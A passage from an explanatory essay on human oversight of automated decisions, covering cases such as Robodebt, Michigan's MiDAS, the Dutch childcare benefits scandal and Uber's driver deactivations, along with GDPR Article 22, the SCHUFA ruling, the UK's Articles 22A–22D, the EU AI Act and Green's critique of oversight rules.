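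Families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in the same month as STAT's report. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and of good faith to continue, because the plans' documents said clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the judge decided only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, not how much influence the software had.

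### The case for requiring reasons

Agencies have good reason to ask officials to explain their overrides. The evidence from bail suggests that many overrides make decisions worse, and having to write down a reason may prevent some of the bad ones. One of the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city might have reconsidered jailing someone if he or she had been required to write "no telephone number" as the reason. If the judge had written it anyway, a defence lawyer would have had a specific reason to challenge.

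When officials give reasons for a decision, other people can also learn from it. In the Mercedes case, New Jersey's Supreme Court could accept one part of the trial judge's reasoning and question another. Without an explanation, the justices would have known only that the judge disagreed with the recommendation. ICE's auditors had this problem with releases that officers had barely explained.

Officials can be asked for reasons when they accept the software's recommendation as well as when they override it. An acceptance can also be careless or biased, and someone who wants to challenge it needs an explanation just as much. The argument for treating overrides differently is that the recommendation already comes with a reason, which is the rule or score behind it. This argument is persuasive if the person affected can see the rule and someone has tested it, but much weaker if the rule is secret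 or leaves out something the official knows about the case.

The effect of scrutiny also seems to depend on what officials have to justify. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some volunteers in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These volunteers checked the automation more, missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. They had to answer for the result whether or not they had followed the software, whereas an official who has to explain only overrides can avoid explaining anything by agreeing with it.

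Asking officials for reasons in every case would take time they need for checking. If an official has seven hours for 60 cases, spending two minutes writing reasons for each takes two hours and leaves five minutes a case for everything else. Officials will probably start pasting in standard phrases. An agency that wants to know why its staff accept recommendations may have to ask about a random sample of cases instead.

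## How benefits agencies moved judgement from caseworkers to system designers

In many benefits agencies, no official looks at most cases, because software applies judgements that system designers made in advance. This leaves officials less room to overrule the software than a rule requiring them to type a reason for every override.

The political scientist Michael Lipsky described the older arrangement in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Street-level bureaucrats are public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with people and have a lot of freedom in deciding what those people get. Because rules never cover every situation and these workers are always short of time, they develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that the routines become the policy. For example, a legislature can promise help to people who are unable to work, but a caseworker decides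 who counts as unable to work.

### From street level to system level

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced what happened to this freedom when Dutch agencies bought computers. One of their two examples is the student grants agency, where until the 1960s officials decided who was gifted enough and poor enough to get a grant. The officials knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to see how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford one could pay for their own education.

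At first the computers only stored records and printed letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. A template for decision letters needs a fixed set of categories, and fixed categories need a fixed set of questions. By the early 1980s the software proposed each decision, and in practice officials pressed a button to accept it. This was nominal review, human sign-off that satisfies a rule on paper but has no real chance of changing the outcome. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected. Later, students entered their own data, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too.

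Bovens and Zouridis call the intermediate stage a screen-level bureaucracy and the last stage a system-level bureaucracy.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of software | Supports the official | Leads the process | Decides |
| Human involvement in each case | Full | Partial | None |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
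| Discretion the law leaves | Ample | Little | None |

Discretion remains in the last column, but it belongs to the designer, who decides once for everyone what a vague legal term means. The designers of the student grants system coded the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. An official who misread those rules would have affected only their own students. Kentucky's legislators set their bail cut-off in a public law, whereas a designer can make an equally important choice without anyone outside the agency noticing.

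Software can also apply a rule too strictly. The second example is traffic fines. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a road sign was missing. After 1990, a camera recorded the speed, a computer issued the fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction. Bovens and Zouridis call this "digital rigidity" and argue that ignoring relevant circumstances is arbitrary in its own way.

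They limit their account to large agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of cases, and do not claim that it covers teaching, nursing or policing. They suggest in a footnote that the screen-level stage may be the worst of the three. An earlier Dutch study had found that most errors happened when software supported only part of a decision, because civil servants relied on it too heavily.

### Robodebt and the averaged year

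Australia's Department of Human Services calculated benefits from what a person earned each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019 it ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpayments. It compared the income people had declared with the tax office's record of what their employers had paid them. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often a whole year. If that average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system raised a debt. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the official inquiry's overview of the scheme.

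Take an invented student who works for ten fortnights a year and earns A$1,300 in each, a total of A$13,000. She claims nothing while she is working. For the other 16 fortnights she studies, earns nothing, says so truthfully and receives the full benefit. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight (the real rates were different). The system calculates:

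- Average income: A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: (A$500 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$175 a fortnight
- Debt: A$175 × 16 = A$2,800

She owes nothing, but the system bills her for A$2,800 plus a 10% penalty, A$3,080 in total. Averaging over the ten fortnights she worked would have given the right answer, but employers did not have to report which part of the financial year someone had worked. Averaging over the whole year is accurate only for people with steady earnings. An expert who wrote a report for the inquiry explained on Austaxpolicy that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

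The department had compared the same records for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for investigation. A compliance officer then read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, got detailed pay records from the employer. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the planned savings depended on handling most of them without staff. Claimants had to do the investigating, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online.

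The department raised an averaged debt against anyone who did not reply. Only about 40% of people had made contact in trials in 2015, so the department could have predicted that many would not reply when it began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

Many people noticed the mistake, some before the scheme started. In November 2014 a manager at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, wrote that the method was "flawed" because the law required a fortnightly assessment (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told a supervisor and an internal help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists".

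Taylor wrote this before the online system opened, when staff were still handling cases under a manual version of the scheme. That version also treated the tax office's figures as enough to raise a debt if nobody replied. At least one of the humans in the loop saw the error, but the instructions left no room to act on it, even before automation removed their role.

Taylor could complain, but only senior officials could change the rule. They had a reason to keep it, because the government had already counted the savings in its budget. The proposal that went to Cabinet had not mentioned averaging and had wrongly said that the department would assess income the same way as before. Taylor emailed the head of the department in February 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards. Another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, sued the government in 2026, alleging that she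 was mistreated after raising concerns with superiors, according to *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026).

Outside checks failed in a similar way. Reversing one decision in a system-level agency helps one person but does not change the rule. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, cancelled a number of debts because averaged income could not prove a debt existed. The department complied in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level of review, so other claimants could not easily learn about them.

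Two claimants took the department to the Federal Court in 2019. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averages alone could not establish a debt. In November the minister announced that the department would stop relying on them. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

Redress is still under way. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million that the government paid in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027, while payments to those who asked for an individual assessment should start in mid-2028. Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people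 registered and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford*, concludes that Mark Withnell intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson, who had emailed concerns about averaging in January 2015, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared four others of corruption and did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

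Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. Bovens and Zouridis had suggested in 2002 putting agencies' decision trees on the internet. The commission also called for better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and a process for managers to respond to it.

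### MiDAS and fraud by default

Michigan made a similar mistake but accused people of something more serious. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' reports. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which a federal appeals court considered in 2019, alleged that the system spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter. This could make someone who worked for only part of the quarter appear to have hidden income in the other weeks.

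When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. Fraud requires intent, and a missing reply is poor evidence of intent, particularly when the questions went to an online account that the person stopped using after finding work. The agency could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

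The missing human step was an investigator deciding whether someone had lied on purpose. The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS had made about 40,000 of them without any human involvement, and the agency reversed 85% of those. Staff had been involved to some extent in about 22,600 more, of which the agency reversed 44%. Staff may have prevented some mistakes, though the two groups of cases could have differed from the start. But a 44% reversal rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud, and it shows that having some human involvement does not ensure reliable decisions.

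Claimants often discovered the problem when the state took their tax refunds. Their lawyers and the United Auto Workers union brought a federal lawsuit in 2015. The agency's staff could not stop the automated findings because they never saw them. In the cases staff did handle, they may have relied on the same records and questionnaires that had led the software to make errors, but the agency's figures do not show why staff made so many mistakes.

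The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million after its review. Michigan's legislators later barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer had identified a discrepancy. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for breaches of their constitutional rights. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement that year, and a judge gave it final approval in 2024.

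### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance and can reclaim it later if they were not entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for a manual check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

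The authority used the risk model only to choose whom to check. Families lost so much money because of how the authority interpreted the law. Parents had to pay a share of the childcare bill themselves, and those who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose the entire year's allowance. If a parent received €9,000 and could prove paying only €900 of their €1,000 share, the authority might demand the full €9,000 back. It also treated some parents as fraudsters on weak grounds and refused to let them repay in instalments.

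Officials still checked these files, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they got no explanation of why the model had given someone a high score. Officials who thought a demand was too harsh also couldn't choose a smaller amount, because their employer interpreted the law as all-or-nothing. ICE's officers, by contrast, had lost an option because it was removed from their software.

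Parents and their lawyers complained for years. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers did not follow the advice. The National Ombudsman publicly criticised the authority that August, and journalists and two members of parliament kept investigating.

Staff could not easily have stopped the demands, because the Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019. An official who reduced a demand before then would have contradicted both judges and managers. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report, blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. It had promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and officials were still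 processing claims in 2025. By then, Palmen had become the junior minister in charge of redress.

The risk model's use of nationality supports the common view that the scandal was a failure of algorithms, but a fairer model would only have changed which parents faced the same ruinous demands. The case also complicates Bovens and Zouridis's account, because the people who removed discretion were mostly legislators, senior officials and judges, and a rigid rule could have done similar damage in a paper-based system.

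### The case for automating benefits decisions

The old Dutch grants office shows why an agency might want less discretion, since applicants may get more equal decisions where nobody knows them. Software that assesses a student's income is not influenced by whether the student came by car, and it gives a girl the same amount as a boy unless someone has written a rule that treats them differently. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on similar agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose sharply when software fully supported them. Busch and Henriksen, in *Digital discretion*, reviewed 44 articles and suggested that moving discretion into software can strengthen ethical and democratic values, though it can weaken professional and relational ones.

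Speed matters to claimants too. Someone who has just lost a job needs money that week, and a computer can approve a simple claim in seconds. If software handles the routine claims, caseworkers have more time for the difficult ones, unless the agency cuts caseworkers' jobs to save money.

Automated mistakes can also be easier to trace. Once Australia's government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for the debts that depended on it and refund people who had never complained. No one could list the Dutch students whom an official had turned down arbitrarily. But tracing automated mistakes this way depends on somebody admitting them, and by then the software may have repeated them hundreds of thousands of times.

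None of the three failures is a strong argument against automating a lawful, well-tested rule. Robodebt's rule was unlawful whether a person or a computer applied it, and the Royal Commission accepted that automation "done well" could improve government services, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The commission also called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. These views are compatible because an experienced compliance officer with the power to stop a debt would have protected many people from Robodebt's rule, but would have had much less to add to a lawful, well-tested one.

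Even a good rule will not suit everyone. Bovens and Zouridis therefore recommend hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from a rule when the result would be clearly unjust, and a guarantee that staff will assess a person's situation on request. Both remedies rely on the claimant to ask, and many people whom Robodebt harmed did not know they had grounds to object because the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

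### Choosing whom to investigate

Before Robodebt, Australia used discrepancies found by data-matching to select files for an officer to examine. Robodebt treated the same kind of discrepancy as proof of a debt. Many agencies now promise that software will only select cases and staff will make the decisions.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps select claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, for a Targeted Case Review. In these reviews, staff check whether the payments are correct. International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) quotes the department's assurance that these decisions "will always be made by a DWP member of staff". Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior civil servant, said it would consider alternatives if the model did not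 perform as expected. The department credits the reviews with saving £1.7 billion so far.

The assurance addresses the worry that a computer will stop someone's benefit, but some critics object to the review itself. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so most people reviewed have to produce evidence and worry about their income although their payments were correct. They also say that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and people from outside the UK. The department keeps some of the new model's criteria secret so that fraudsters cannot work around them, which also makes it harder for claimants to find out why they were picked.

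A good model could reduce this burden. At the current rate, 1,000 reviews find 210 errors and trouble 790 people whose payments were right. If a model doubled the success rate to 42%, 500 reviews would find the same 210 errors and trouble only 290 such people. If the department kept doing 1,000 reviews, it would find 420 errors and trouble 580. The benefit to claimants therefore depends partly on the number of reviews, which caseworkers don't decide.

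An average improvement could still leave one group worse off. If the model flags disabled people more often than their errors justify, a disabled person with a correct claim is more likely to face a review than other people with correct claims. Even if the caseworker handles the review perfectly and finds nothing wrong, they cannot undo the weeks of worry. Caseworkers also see only the claims that the model sends them, so they cannot notice whom it leaves out. Unless the department reviews some claims at random, it will face the same selective labels problem as researchers who study bail.

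### A public register and the caseworker's final say

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use, partly in response to scandals like the Dutch one. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one Dutch city's register, which listed 18 systems in use. The paper concentrates on Avola, a tool that applies the legal rules on welfare eligibility to a person's data and advises caseworkers whether that person qualifies. In the register, the city classes Avola as high risk and stresses that it makes no automatic decisions, because the caseworker has the final say.

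The researchers interviewed city staff. Their workshops included some of those staff, two civil society organisations and staff of the municipal ombudsman, who handles complaints about the city. One participant pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers used that final say. Caseworkers might be short of time, or might have to justify themselves to quality-control staff whenever they departed from Avola's advice. De Troya and colleagues call the register's statement a "comforting but shaky reassurance".

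They also read the city's unpublished assessment of how Avola might affect people's rights. The register stated only that the city had done one. When asked how it measured errors, the city had said they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. The assessment also noted that the city did not track error metrics. Without them, the city cannot know how often Avola is wrong or how often caseworkers notice its errors.

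The study had only eight participants, and none of them was a caseworker who used the tool. It describes a hypothetical official who approves a mistaken refusal, based on out-of-date data, because the software seems simply to apply the law. Avola's caseworkers may be catching every error, but to find out, the city would have to measure the share of errors they catch.

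## Laws that require a human decision-maker

The Dutch city had a legal reason to stress that its caseworkers have the final say over Avola's advice. European data protection law is much stricter about decisions that software makes alone than about decisions in which software advises a person. An organisation can therefore avoid the strict rules by involving a person in the decision, and courts and regulators have had to work out how much that person must do.

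### What an organisation gains from a nominal reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards.

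Suppose a benefits agency's software refuses 10,000 applications a year. If the refusals take effect automatically, the agency needs a law that allows this and must provide the safeguards required by Article 22 of the GDPR. An employee could instead click "confirm" on each refusal, which at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours a year. If those clicks count as human decisions, the agency avoids Article 22 for less than a week's wages, and applicants get the same refusals without the safeguards.

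In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) warns of this incentive to rubber-stamp. Green also points out that a rule about solely automated decisions does not cover most of the contested government systems, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision. Such a rule would not have covered any of the bail or child protection tools described earlier.

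European data protection authorities saw the loophole early, and their 2018 guidance on the GDPR required human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". But Article 22 does not contain the word "meaningful", so it was up to the courts to decide whether the article imposes that requirement.

### When the score is already the decision

Sometimes one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to pay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the company explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

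The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap, because the credit agency SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would have had no duty under Article 22 of the GDPR, while the bank had made the decision but could not explain the score.

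After this ruling, a human signature at the bank is no longer enough to show that a person made the decision, and the override rate becomes legal evidence. But the court did not specify how strongly a decision must draw on the score. A lender that departs from the score in 1% of cases would probably fail the test. It is much harder to predict how a court would judge a benefits office that departed from it in 18% of cases, as bail judges did in the mid-Atlantic city. A low override rate could also mean that staff checked every file and found the software right. The case concerned two separate companies, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to an agency that calculates scores for its own caseworkers.

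### Uber's reviewers, and the accounts nobody reviewed

The taxi platform Uber has tested Article 22 of the GDPR by closing some drivers' accounts after a token human review and others after no human review.

The first dispute involved drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber told the Amsterdam district court that a specialist team of employees had looked at the cases, and the court accepted this in March 2021. A month later the same court treated other dismissals as solely automated and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had not defended that case, so the default judgment is weak evidence of how a court would decide a contested one.

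In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed with the lower court in the contested case. It found that the employees' part in the decisions had been little more than symbolic. They had worked from an office in Kraków, the drivers had not had a chance to give their side, and Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. A company that relies on human review may therefore have to produce evidence about its reviewers and their part in the decisions. The court ordered Uber to explain how it had reached the decisions. Uber did not fully comply, and that October the district court ordered it to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalties, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing*.

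The second dispute began when 171 French drivers went to a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained to France's data protection authority. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty yet under the GDPR.

*When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes at length from the Dutch authority's statement about software that Uber used to track drivers' behaviour and customers' reviews between 2018 and 2022. The software automatically deactivated a driver's account if it detected possible fraud or if the driver's ratings were too low, and drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. "There was no human assessment here," the authority wrote. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about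 the automated decisions, and noted that Uber has since stopped both violations.

CNIL, the French authority that worked with the Dutch on the case, explains the legal reasoning in *Automated decisions* (2026). Both temporary and permanent deactivations were automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention", and they significantly affected drivers because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn. By the same logic, a benefits agency that automatically suspends someone's payments while its staff investigate would have made a significant decision, even if it later paid the arrears.

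Uber disputes the facts as well as the size of the fine. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), and is still challenging two earlier Dutch fines.

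If the fine stands, it will show that an organisation can be fined heavily for having no reviewer, but not how good a reviewer has to be, because the Dutch authority found that there wasn't one. In separate draft guidance in March 2025, the authority had argued that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when a case calls for it.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the basis for the fine, may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which decisions may be automated. A company could then automate a decision that a contract requires, even if a human could make it.

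### Britain's new definition

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Article 22A writes into law the test that regulators had been using, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts some automated decisions, 22C sets out safeguards, and 22D lets ministers declare whether particular arrangements count as meaningful involvement.

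The reform gives organisations less reason to add a nominal reviewer. An organisation used to need one of three exceptions before it could automate a significant decision. It can now automate most of these decisions if it informs people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. For those decisions, adding a nominal reviewer only spares it from providing these safeguards.

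Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, still face tighter limits. They need either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law. Organisations are probably now most tempted to add a nominal reviewer to these decisions, which include many about disability benefits.

The data protection regulator published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person whose involvement is meaningful should:

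- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A person has to carry out this review in every case, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks do not count, because unchecked cases have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either.

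This requirement could be hard to meet. The official in the earlier example had 60 files and time to check only 13 of them fully. If the two minutes left for each of the other 47 is too short to take the relevant data into account, those decisions are solely automated, even if the official's job description says otherwise. To check every file fully, the agency would need about three and a half officials instead of one. It could also accept that the 47 decisions are automated and provide the safeguards, which might help applicants more than a hurried look.

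The ICO's draft sets no minimum time for review, and an organisation can satisfy most of the tests with paperwork, such as a training certificate to show the reviewer's competence and a written policy to show their authority. Only the last test depends on what the reviewer did with a particular file. The ICO advises organisations to record how the human was involved, but not how often reviewers find mistakes. In the draft's example of meaningful involvement, a manager looks at data from an automated clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness, a description that could fit a manager who has never decided against a warning.

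The draft treats some automatic outcomes as human decisions because a person set the rule in advance, as when a business decides which payment cards to accept. It also lists tax bills, penalties and refusals of benefits among the decisions with legal effects. An agency that ran a scheme like Robodebt might argue that officials had chosen income averaging as a rule and the software only applied it. That argument should fail, because the software was drawing a conclusion about each person's earnings, but the draft does not rule it out.

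Organisations may also misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The regulator spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate parts of recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

The campaign group EPIC told the regulator that its guidance is too narrow, because a human could press a button while the software makes all the meaningful decisions. As written, the five tests cover this case, but somebody would have to investigate to detect it, because the applicant sees only a letter with an official's name on it.

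The tests could still change. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and the regulator indicated that final guidance would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. The code was still forthcoming on 9 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

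### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for high-risk uses of AI that apply whether or not a person makes the final decision, so an agency gains little by adding a nominal reviewer. The listed uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits, rating creditworthiness, assessing risks in immigration cases and helping judges research and apply the law. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions, but not if the system profiles people.

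Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to build them so that a person can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must enable that person, as far as is appropriate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Officers using ICE's tool after 2017 could still override a recommendation to detain someone, which is what Article 14 would have required, but the article does not require the software to be able to recommend release.

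Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The Act does not define support, but an official could reasonably argue that it includes enough time to read the file. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months, and tell people when a listed system makes or helps make a decision about them.

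Article 14 also names automation bias, which is unusual in a law. Providers have to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, particularly when it gives recommendations. Because the requirement is for awareness, a provider could respond with an on-screen warning or a page in the manual. Research that Green cites found that automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify what the automation had done.

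The duty also falls on the software company, which has less influence over the problem than the deployer. The deployer decides how many cases an official gets and whether a manager queries every rejection, but Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not mention automation bias. A demanding regulator could read the two articles together and expect an agency to show that its staff catch mistakes, but the text does not require agencies to test this.

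These duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance.

The Act may not cover some of the software in this field, because its definition of AI is meant to exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. That exclusion would probably have applied to Robodebt's averaging, and it might apply to a tool like Avola if the tool only applies the welfare rules. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers automated processing of any kind.

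### American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum on AI that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. This scope is closer to the SCHUFA ruling than to the wording of Article 22, which refers to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

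The 2025 memorandum gave agencies a year to test such systems, assess their impact, train the staff who use them, arrange suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The agency decides what oversight is suitable. A Biden-era memorandum had also told agencies to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable, but the 2025 one dropped that instruction.

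Some states have stricter rules for particular decisions. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial of a claim or treatment request that a health insurer makes on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds, as a former Cigna doctor described, would plainly break this law. The insurer also cannot automate the denials and offer safeguards instead. But a nominal review remains the cheapest way to appear to comply, and the patient cannot see how long the doctor spent on the file. The word "solely" is as uncertain here as it is in Europe, because a doctor who glances at the diagnosis before accepting the software's answer has also relied on the diagnosis.

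Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review", which its law defines as review by trained people who have the authority to alter the decision. Judges and caseworkers could meet that standard even if they rarely catch mistakes.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 official documents, including laws, bills and guidance, that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them into three groups. Twenty restrict or regulate solely automated decisions. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and ten of those concern risk assessment tools used in American criminal justice and child welfare. Seven call for "meaningful" human input.

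The first kind of rule is easy to evade, for the reasons already given. Many of these laws also offer a human review after the decision, but this helps only people who know about it and can pursue it. PPC Land reports that research by the Dutch authority found nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention.

Rules that rely on discretion assume that officials will use it well. Green cites experiments in which people discounted accurate advice and followed inaccurate advice. Green also cites studies in which American judges overrode recommendations to release defendants more often when the defendant was Black.

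"Meaningful" oversight usually means that officials can disagree with the software, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green doubts that these conditions help much. Officials in high-stakes settings can already disagree with the software. In some experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. People who see a risk score also tend to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without noticing.

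In Green's view, these rules also come close to contradicting themselves. An agency buys software because it expects the software to predict better than its staff, then asks the same staff to identify the software's bad predictions. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided the scores did not determine the sentence, and it upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence.

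Green's second objection is that a human check makes it easier for an agency's leaders to adopt a poor system, because the person doing the checking can take the blame when it fails. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, whose investigation the chief called "sloppy". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the system.

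Given the evidence since 2022, it is too broad to say that people cannot oversee algorithms. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool, but some beat it. Green's narrower claim, that lawmakers require human oversight without evidence that it will work in the setting concerned, is much harder to dispute.

### Whether a flawed check is better than none

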